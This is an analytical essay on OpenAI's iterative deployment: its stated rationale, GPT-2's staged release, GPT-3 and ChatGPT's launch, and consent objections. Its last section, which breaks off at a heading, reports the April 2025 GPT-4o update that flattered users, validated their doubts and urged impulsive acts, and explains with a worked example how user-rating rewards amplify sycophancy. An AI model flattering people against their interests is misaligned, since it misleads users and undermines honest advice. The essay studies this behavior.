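# Iterative Deployment as a Way for Society to Discover Norms for AI Behavior

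## What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems for real use, learning from what happens, and revising the system or its rules before and after the next release. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term for its approach and has defended it in several public statements since 2023. Staged release is a similar practice in which a developer publishes a system in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, leaving time between steps to study the effects.

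Part of the case for iterative deployment is ordinary engineering, because companies find faults in a product once people use it, some of which would never have turned up in a laboratory. OpenAI also claims that early contact with AI systems helps people work out norms for them together. A norm here is a shared standard for what an AI system should or should not do, which people expect others to uphold.

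Critics answer that people get used to whatever a company releases, and that the company's choice of what to revise is then mistaken for a decision by society. Outcomes alone will not settle this dispute, because both sides can cite the same events as support. For example, a company might launch a feature and change something after people complain, and the complaints then die down.

### OpenAI's wording from 2023 to 2026

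In February 2023, OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans, would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI wrote that this would also let society and AI "co-evolve", and let people collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". It favored this approach because most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult".

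OpenAI proposed that society agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI and that individual users have a lot of discretion within them. It hoped the world's institutions would eventually agree on the bounds, and in the meantime it planned "experiments for external input". It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

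In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), OpenAI described how ordinary people take part in iterative deployment. Because there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", it releases systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by the technology "should have a significant say in how AI develops further", and that firsthand experience had brought stakeholders into the conversation more effectively. It did not specify how it would take their views into account.

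The emphasis varies with the speaker. Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that iterative deployment meant "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems". In his account, published as *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), the developer learns about risk and misuse, and society gets to "understand and prepare for AI". He does not describe people using the process to work out what they want from AI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, went much further in a talk to students, excerpted in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024). He said that more capable models would call for smaller and more frequent releases, and that this would be key to how all the stakeholders "negotiate what the rules of AI need to be". He added that how to do it was not yet "super obvious".

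By early 2025 OpenAI was basing its case for iterative deployment on a theory of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the older view, extra caution with today's systems was practice for the arrival of AGI. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Its example of the older thinking was GPT-2, the 2019 language model that it at first held back. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting that history, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). He also thought the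 new text tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version that called the caution of the GPT-2 period "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems; OpenAI's page now uses the slightly less judgmental "outsized".

In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI repeated that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology", and then described two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a normal technology, like the printing press or the internet, and that people will get a chance to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything humanity has seen before, in which case society may struggle to adapt in the "normal way". OpenAI applied the first view to systems roughly as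 capable as those of the time and did not rule out the second for later systems. This is a concession, because co-evolution takes time that society may not have if the second school is right.

Two months later, Kevin Frazier and Ziad Reslan (2026) discussed the strategy in a dedicated episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal and security publication Lawfare. They covered its rationale and whether it had always worked as intended. Reslan is on OpenAI's product policy staff. Lawfare's description calls the approach "complex and, at times, controversial".

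The company's most recent general statement, Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026), now puts iterative deployment under the heading "Resilience", next to defenses against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. Altman wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and to "figure out the best path forward together", because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". In 2023, OpenAI had described a gradual transition as allowing people to figure out what they want, whereas Altman's 2026 statement has society contending with what arrives and omits the earlier phrase about low stakes. Under a separate heading, "Democratization", Altman promised that key decisions about AI would go through democratic processes and not rest with AI labs alone, but he did not explain how those processes connect with release.

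### Three claims in one rationale

OpenAI's statements mix three claims about iterative deployment. The first is that the company learns how its systems fail and how people misuse them (developer learning). The second is that people, firms and governments get time to adjust (social adaptation). The third is that contact with released systems lets people work out which AI behavior they endorse (norm discovery).

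Any of these can be true without the others. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had improved GPT-4's accuracy by drawing mainly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content. If that figure is right, this is a good example of a developer learning from use, but nobody discovered a norm, because everyone already agreed that a chatbot should get its facts right. People can also adapt without discovering a norm. A teacher who stops setting take-home essays because of chatbots has adapted to them but may still dislike them intensely.

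OpenAI is also inconsistent about including norm discovery among the purposes of iterative deployment. When it summarized those purposes in 2025, it listed a better understanding of safety and misuse, time for society to adapt, and getting the benefits of AI into people's hands. Elsewhere in the same text, it said that society should set "broad bounds" for AI behavior, but it didn't explain how releasing a model would produce them. OpenAI can point to results for developer learning, but for norm discovery it has given only reasons to expect it and no worked example.

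### Norms, defaults and the Model Spec

Suppose a company releases an assistant that remembers everything its user has ever typed and brings it up unprompted. Within a year, most people have come across one. They now hold a descriptive norm, a belief about what is commonly done, in this case that assistants remember. That doesn't determine whether they also hold an injunctive norm, a belief about what people approve or disapprove of. A person can be sure that all assistants remember and that people find it creepy.

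Every release directly changes descriptive norms, which are about what is common. The worry about iterative deployment is that injunctive norms, which are about what people consider acceptable, will then shift to match through normalization. Normalization means that people come to accept a behavior because it has become familiar or common, without judging it on its merits.

A system's default is how it behaves when neither the user nor the developer of an application has asked for anything else. Defaults matter a good deal because, for example, if memory is on by default, it is on for everyone who never opens the settings. In 2023, OpenAI expected the "default setting" of its products to be "quite constrained" and easy for users to change. Since 2024, it has stated how its models should behave, including by default, in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revises and has invited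 the public to comment on. The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's intentions, and is evidence of a norm in the wider sense only if people outside the company share the standard.

### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI has never laid out the case for norm discovery as a formal argument, but the parts are all there in its statements, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. Nobody can settle the norms for AI behavior in advance, because nobody can foresee what the systems will do or what people will do with them.
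2. Contact with a real system makes people better judges of it.
3. The stakes are low while the systems are weak, so a bad release costs little.
4. People's reactions reach the developer and change how the system behaves.
5. If a release turns out to be a mistake, someone can reverse it.
6. Therefore early release, with revision, lets people work out which AI behavior they endorse, and get it.

None of the premises is silly, and none is obviously true. They also need different kinds of evidence.

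OpenAI supports the claim about foresight with experts' poor record of prediction. That record shows that people are bad at forecasting effects, but judging conduct is a different task. People can know that forging letters is wrong without ever receiving a forged letter, and some norms for AI may likewise follow from standards people already hold. Dated objections from before a launch would be evidence of this. If outsiders or the company's own staff had already described and condemned a behavior, the release may have shown how bad the problem was, but it wasn't needed to find the norm.

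Experiments could test whether contact with a system improves people's judgment of it. Ideally, some people would use the system while others only read an accurate description of it, and researchers would compare what each group knows and approves of. If the users end up with truer beliefs and better reasons, contact has informed them. If they know no more than the readers and only object less, that looks like normalization. Systems also often affect people who don't use them. Someone who appears in a stranger's AI-generated picture has had a kind of contact with the system, but a survey of users would miss it.

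When OpenAI described the stakes as "relatively low" in 2023, it meant low compared with AGI, which is a lenient standard. A weak system with an enormous number of users can still seriously harm some of them, so what matters is how large the harm was, who bore it, and whether they had agreed to take part. The premise will also stop holding at some point, as OpenAI more or less concedes. It wrote in 2025 that the risks of some future models might become unacceptable even relative to their benefits, and that it might then test in secure settings or limit a model to trusted users. This makes sense as safety policy, but it conflicts with norm discovery. If only trusted users can use a system, the public can't learn from using it, so iterative deployment provides the least experience with the systems for which norms matter most.

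Reactions certainly reach OpenAI, but the question is which ones and what the company does with them. It can run an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and others the old one, and compare their ratings and usage. It can turn ratings into a reward signal, a score used in training that makes a model more likely to produce highly rated responses. It can also learn about reactions from newspapers or regulators. These channels provide different kinds of information. A click records what somebody liked at that moment, which may differ from the norm they think everyone should uphold, even when they would personally enjoy an exception. Evidence that a reaction influenced a decision would show who objected, who inside the company heard the objection, and what changed as a result.

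Altman promised in 2026 that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct". The test of that promise is whether the company has withdrawn a release at a loss to itself and kept it withdrawn. OpenAI said in 2023 that public standards for when a developer should "pull a model from production use" were important. Without them, the developer decides what counts as a mistake. A company can't take back a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

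### The Collingridge dilemma

Iterative deployment addresses a problem older than AI, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't yet tell what its effects will be, because the effects only show once many people use it. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

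Early release seems to offer a way out of Collingridge's dilemma. It breaks one big, irreversible choice into many small ones, and each release provides information while there is still time to act on it. OpenAI's complaint about planning in a vacuum corresponds to Collingridge's problem of knowledge, and its phrase about low stakes corresponds to the period when control is still easy.

But releasing a model also makes it harder to change. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to promote wider use of AI, and it offered its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies build them into their own products. Each of those products is a reason not to change the underlying model. Users form habits, competitors copy the feature, and investors come to expect the revenue. A release therefore increases knowledge about the model but reduces control over it. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends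 on which happens faster, and that will differ from one behavior to another. A company may learn within days that its chatbot insults people, but it takes about ten years to learn how ten years of chatbot tutoring affects children, and schools will have reorganized around it long before then.

Smaller steps, as Altman proposed at Stanford, help with some of this, because a modest change is easier to inspect and undo. But it is also easier to accept without much scrutiny, and a long series of changes that were each too small to refuse can add up to something people would have refused as a whole. The lessons from one system also do not always apply to the next. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". This is presumably true for the public as well as for engineers, since people who have made up their minds about a chatbot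 that answers questions would still have to decide what they think of one that spends their money.

### Discovery, creation and adaptation

"Co-evolve" is a slippery word in this context, because it fits at least three things that might happen after a release.

In the earlier example of the assistant that remembers everything, a woman's assistant mentions her old illness while a colleague is looking at the screen, and she is appalled. She already believed that people should keep what they are told in confidence, but she hadn't applied that belief to software. This is discovery in the strict sense, because she learned from using the product what her existing commitments implied. Other people who hear the facts, including those who have never used the product, would tend to agree with her.

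Now suppose the question is whether an assistant may mention last month's conversation when its user returns to the same subject. Perhaps nobody had even an implicit view on that. People try it, argue about it, and create a norm, but they might have created a different one if the first popular product had worked differently. This is a legitimate way for a norm to form, and plenty of good manners began that way. But since the norm depends partly on whoever built the first product, it matters much more in this case who helped shape it and whether people had alternatives while they were making up their minds.

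People might instead adapt by no longer telling the assistant anything private. They change their behavior without changing their opinion of constant memory, or they no longer bother to have one. Adaptation becomes normalization if they eventually come to think constant memory is fine because every assistant has it.

These look much alike on a company's dashboard because in each case complaints rise and then fall. Telling them apart takes evidence from before the release, the reasons people give afterwards, and some sign of what they choose once they have a real alternative. OpenAI recognized that norms can change for the worse, and in its 2025 text it listed "shifts in dominant values and societal norms" among the possible harms of AI, under societal disruption. It did not say how to distinguish such a shift from society figuring out what it wants.

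### Four questions to ask of a release

Neither OpenAI nor its critics have supplied a test, but the premises suggest one, in the form of four questions about any particular release.

People can judge only the AI behavior they encounter, with whatever explanation comes with it. They have little to judge when the company releases a feature without announcing it, or when only the company knows the feature's drawbacks.

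The company may have based its decision on the reactions of paying subscribers, a random sample of the population, people the system harmed, or a senator. If it acted on one group's reaction and the others would have disagreed, it learned only that group's preference.

Public objections can prompt a revision without determining what the new rule will be. Thousands of people might object, for example, and the company might then choose a fix based on its own sense of what is reasonable, or on what keeps users coming back.

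Iterative deployment can show whether people want a feature only if dropping the feature is a possible outcome. If every outcome is an improved version of the feature, the process can show only which version people prefer. OpenAI ruled out one kind of refusal in 2023, when it wrote that it did not believe it "possible or desirable" for society to stop the development of AGI forever. That position still allows people to reject a particular behavior or product. The clearest evidence that they could do so would be a feature that its maker wanted to keep but permanently removed because people rejected it.

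## From GPT-2's staged release to ChatGPT's public launch

OpenAI traces iterative deployment back to GPT-2, its 2019 language model. In April 2026 Altman wrote that the company's nervousness about publishing GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry", but that it led OpenAI to discover the strategy. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months, in a process that mostly involved researchers. Three years later, it released ChatGPT to the general public in a single day.

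### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. On subjects common online, it produced reasonable samples about half the time. It also made factual errors, sometimes writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, and cited such concerns as the reason for publishing only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build an equivalent of the full model, but expected its decision to limit how many would do so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications.

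Some researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay published the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but it stopped short of saying that OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate. Most people in the debate had access only to the small model and some samples hand-picked by OpenAI. A few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration version, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

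The February announcement promised a public discussion of the strategy within six months but did not commit to releasing more models. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. (It originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.) It also published a large set of GPT-2's outputs so that others could study the model's biases and how to detect its text. OpenAI released the 355-million version partly because it believed many other groups could already train a similar model, so withholding it would achieve little.

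In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The post announcing it, *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, reported research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, who had asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would. OpenAI said results like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

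In its August post, OpenAI was also pessimistic about detection. It thought a working detector might need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while current methods reached the low to mid 90s. At that level, most of the posts a detector flags can be genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the genuine posts. It will flag 95 synthetic posts and 495 genuine ones.

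By then, four institutions were studying the unreleased full model: Cornell on disinformation, the Middlebury Institute on extremism, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said it might reconsider in light of a partner's findings or any misuse of the 774-million-parameter version.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports the average credibility scores that Cornell researchers found for the model's three largest versions: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda by doing so themselves for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. OpenAI had seen people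 discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI took the small rise in credibility, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish. But the 774-million-parameter model was the baseline only because OpenAI had already released it. Compared with the version from May, the rise was 0.84 points. When a developer compares each release only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one that the public never has to consider as a whole.

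The reactions that reached OpenAI came from researchers, partner institutions and policymakers. Ordinary people took part as survey subjects, and the February post said the "public at large" would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online". OpenAI chose which factors to consider and how to weigh them. It could have withheld the full model, and said so in August. By November other organizations had released larger models, and OpenAI's stated reason for continuing was to provide a test case of a complete staged release, which would be a reason to finish whatever the process revealed.

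Still, something like a norm began to form. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided not to release its large conversational model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, and pointed out that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. But these developers were copying one another's decisions about what to publish, and nobody was working out how a language model should treat the person using it.

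### OpenAI's changing account of GPT-2

In 2025, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to a discontinuous view of AGI. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it at the time. Nolan also quotes him as saying that "none of it" rested on a discontinuous view of AGI.

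The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In February, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risks of deception, abuse and spam, and its announcement did not mention AGI. By May, it had stages, outside partners and studies between releases, as iterative deployment is supposed to. But it seems to have improvised the stages after the first decision, so Altman's word "discovering" is fair. Brundage helped write the February announcement and the May update, so he is partly defending his own work.

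Altman's "misplaced" is harder to accept, because OpenAI learned that the danger was small partly by releasing weaker versions and watching what happened. People did not flood the internet with GPT-2 propaganda, as far as anyone noticed, and Willison (2024) observed five years later that anyone could train a model of its class from scratch for about $20. But a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. Mowshowitz similarly argues that critics demanded the full model at once, when nobody understood what its effects would be, and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight.

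Brundage's larger complaint was that the 2025 text put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to hold a model back, and made it the default to "just keep shipping". If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, developers should wait less next time, but if it was the first successful trial of iterative deployment, they should keep the waiting and the studies that made it a trial. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, but he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always differ so little.

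### GPT-3 and the waiting list

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and instead gave developers and researchers access through its API from June 2020. It began with a private beta, reviewed what customers proposed to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) describes what the company learned from nearly two years of this.

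OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long texts by hand. When it tested longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

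This is the best early evidence for developer learning. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong in specific ways, and it corrected them by watching real customers. It is weaker evidence of norm discovery, because it was already clear before GPT-3 that people disapprove of quack medicine. It is less clear whether a machine should refuse to write an ugly fantasy that one adult wants to read in private. A public argument about that question might have taught people something, but OpenAI settled it through its own usage rules.

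The same post acknowledged a problem with treating customers as representatives of society. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI took this as a sign that safety and usefulness often go together. But the post added that what benefits a user may harm other people. It gave the example of automated copywriting, which can help whoever publishes the copy while worsening the information everyone else relies on. Those people were not customers and had no channel for complaints.

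By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list, after gaining more confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview" and asked for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Altman reported a million users within five days. Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that the service had reached about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

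ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT-3.5, descended from systems that developers had been using for more than two years, so OpenAI could reasonably regard it as a modest technical step. With GPT-2, the company had waited about three months between releasing one size and the next, and with GPT-3 it had started with a small group and admitted more people as it became more confident. ChatGPT's audience grew as fast as people could sign up, reaching 100 million users in about two months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, says that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the longer studies could not have finished before ChatGPT reached that many people.

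The two releases also let outsiders study different things. OpenAI's partners in 2019 had the full GPT-2 model and could retrain it, measure its biases and build detectors for its output. A researcher with a ChatGPT account could ask it questions and collect the answers, but could not see the model's weights or OpenAI's records of what other people were asking. However, teachers, programmers and lawyers could now form opinions from experience, which very few of them could do in 2019.

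Hosting the model preserved OpenAI's ability to intervene. OpenAI later argued this in a comment on open model weights to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, saying it had been able to disrupt hackers who used its models only because they depended on its servers. It had permanently given up that ability for GPT-2 with the model's final release. Hosting doesn't guarantee that a developer keeps control, though. The image generator Stable Diffusion began with hosted access in 2022, and its weights leaked after 12 days.

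### The consent objection

Some critics think ChatGPT's launch was wrong even if it turned out well. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* starts from the rules bioethicists wrote after Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed syphilis patients for four decades. Taylor argues that generative AI companies experiment on people constantly and without comparable checks. Software companies used to release finished products, but many now keep them in "continual beta" and observe users in real time. People have become so used to this, she writes, that society has practically been set up to supply AI companies with human laboratories.

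The argument is strongest when it rests on OpenAI's own account of its releases. The company says that it releases systems in order to learn what will happen, which is a fair description of an experiment, and the description fits better the more OpenAI stresses how much it learns from deployment. In medicine, people who take part in experiments must first give informed consent, and someone other than the experimenter must approve the plan, because experimenters have an interest in going ahead. ChatGPT's users accepted terms of service, which is a weak form of consent, but nobody else agreed to anything. Taylor mentions students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing cases that do not exist. The teachers who mark those essays and the judges who read those briefs are part of the experiment even if they have never used ChatGPT.

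In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2023) rewrites Altman's remarks on "gradual iterative deployment" as an announcement by a drug company that admits its drug has safety issues but invites people to start taking it "to get a feel for what the world is going to be like". Nobody would accept this from a drug company, and Mizrahi wants AI companies to prove their products safe and effective on informed volunteers before general release.

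The comparison to drug trials works well for consent but less well for method. A drug trial can work because most of a drug's effects occur in the body of the person who takes it. A trial of ChatGPT with 1,000 volunteers would have revealed that it invents citations, but it could hardly have shown how ChatGPT changes homework, because that effect depends on nearly every student in a class having access.

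### Van de Poel's conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues, as OpenAI does, that prediction cannot deal with the unknowns of a new technology. He concludes that introducing one is a social experiment, and asks what makes such an experiment acceptable. A post about his article on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) raises the question of why people would insist on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug when they asked for nothing similar before the iPhone was released.

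Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies his framework to AI at work, counts responsibility as a fifth principle and stresses that the learning should be deliberate and systematic. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* adds that if something is called an experiment, it should be possible to stop or adjust it, and people should be able to withdraw. It also describes one aim of such experiments as "moral learning", meaning learning how values play out in practice and how the balance between them might change. This is close to what OpenAI hopes for from norm discovery, except that these experiments must meet conditions.

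ChatGPT does well on some of these criteria. It was reasonable to expect it to do good, and many people found it useful. OpenAI hosted the model and so could adjust it or switch it off, which it could no longer do with GPT-2 after releasing the full version in November 2019. It is less clear that a company would switch off a product that had drawn 100 million people.

The record on avoiding harm is mixed. OpenAI applied what it had learned from two years of experience with GPT-3, but it abandoned the practice of starting small, which was the most effective way to contain harm. It also deliberately set out to learn from the launch, though mostly about the product. Users could rate ChatGPT's answers, but those ratings gave teachers no way to report that their assignments had stopped working.

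ChatGPT does worst on autonomy and justice. Users could stop using it, but teachers could not opt out of its effects when their students used it. No independent body had to approve the launch. The harms also fell partly on people who benefited little. OpenAI had reported in 2022 that its models were sometimes contributing to job displacement in tasks such as copywriting. It was also unclear who was accountable when something went wrong. Taylor complains that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, although they are the subjects of the experiment.

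### Replies to the objection

The reply that nobody had to use ChatGPT is reasonable for adults who tried it out of curiosity and knew that it made mistakes. It does not apply to non-users, and it applies to fewer users over time, because companies have built generative AI into ordinary software that, as Taylor points out, people would struggle to avoid.

Another reply is that laboratory testing misses how people really use a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him critically and recommends keeping new products in the laboratory until they are "fully tested and made safe". Mehdi's argument is stronger, because OpenAI found with GPT-3 that real use corrected expert forecasts.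 But OpenAI learned this from a private beta with a waiting list and vetted customers. Its experience shows that a developer needs contact with real users, but doesn't settle whether it needs to release to the whole public at once.

I think the most serious reply, and the closest to OpenAI's rationale, is that withholding a system leaves the company to decide alone.

People cannot object to a system they have never seen, and in 2019 GPT-2's critics had to argue from a handful of samples. But a company that releases a system also makes that decision alone. In November 2022 OpenAI chose the date, audience and terms of ChatGPT's launch, and people could respond only afterwards. OpenAI had other options. In 2019 it had given four outside institutions the full GPT-2 model to study before the public had it. A similar arrangement for ChatGPT that included teachers or courts would have been slower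 and less representative than a public launch, but it would have given some of the people affected a say before the decision.

### Whether the launch shortened the time to adapt

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Many people think ChatGPT started such a race. In 2025 OpenAI called the launch a "Rorschach test", saying that people judged it by whether they expected AI progress to be continuous. Mowshowitz replies that the launch's main effects had little to do with that question. He calls it a "starting gun" that massively increased use of language models and spending on them. He adds that a company that releases models the moment they are ready gets others into the habit of doing the same.

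Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, made the case in more detail in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that ChatGPT's success led competitors to speed up or bypass internal safety and ethics reviews, and cited a fast track Google had created for releasing products. They contrasted this with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar.

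According to a New York Times article that November, Altman objected to the report because it criticized OpenAI while praising Anthropic and because criticism from a board member carries weight. His objection concerned Toner's role and did not address the claim about rivals. A better answer to that claim is that someone else would soon have launched a similar product. The example of Claude supports this to some extent, since at least one comparable system already existed, but it also shows that a company could choose to wait. ChatGPT probably led rivals to release their products earlier, but nobody can say with confidence whether by months or by years.

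Even a few months would count against OpenAI's rationale, because the time between releases lets people study one system before they face the next. OpenAI controls only its own schedule. Microsoft and Google both announced chatbots in February 2023, so a teacher who first heard of ChatGPT in December had three companies' products to deal with before the end of the school year.

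## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Since launching ChatGPT, OpenAI has kept changing the models behind it, sometimes with little notice. It added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

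*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, gives the timeline. The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had gone beyond flattery to validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

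### How user ratings enter an update

To build an update, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. Then it has the model write its own responses, scores them with several reward signals, and trains the model further on those scores. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Much of the model's behavior depends on how heavily OpenAI weights each signal.

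User preferences enter this process twice. During training, OpenAI can turn the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT's answers into a reward signal. Before launch, it runs an A/B test that records which of two answers a small number of users prefer. The same bias can therefore affect both steps. If people tend to reward flattery, the training signal will make the model more flattering, and the A/B test will then show that people like it.

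The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's longer account, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, expressed surprise that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

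### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can reverse a model's preferences. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job to pursue a weak business idea. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5. User ratings score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If *w* is the share of the total weight given to user ratings, the combined scores are:

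- candid answer: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

The two answers score equally when *w* is one third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.64 to 0.56, but at 0.4 the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal is the same in both cases, but at the higher weight it no longer decides the outcome.

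Training can magnify even a lead as small as 0.04. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealization in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before this training and β is 25. Training lowers that share to about 3% if ratings carry a weight of 0.2, but raises it to about 40% if they carry a weight of 0.4. With the 0.4 weight, doubling β to 50 raises it to about 65%.

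Shapira and colleagues prove that under light training pressure, sycophancy increases if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier pressure, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers can increase it even when corrections earn more on average. A model that almost never endorses false beliefs before this training will hardly change. The researchers trace the problem to the people who compare answers to produce the training data, because a reward learned from their choices reflects any preference they have for agreement. In their computational experiments, reward gaps favoring agreement were common and shifted the model's behavior in every setup they considered.

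This supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The proofs are about choices between pairs of answers, not thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI has not published the weights it used. The company also called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and thought several of the changes might have contributed.

### The testers who disagreed

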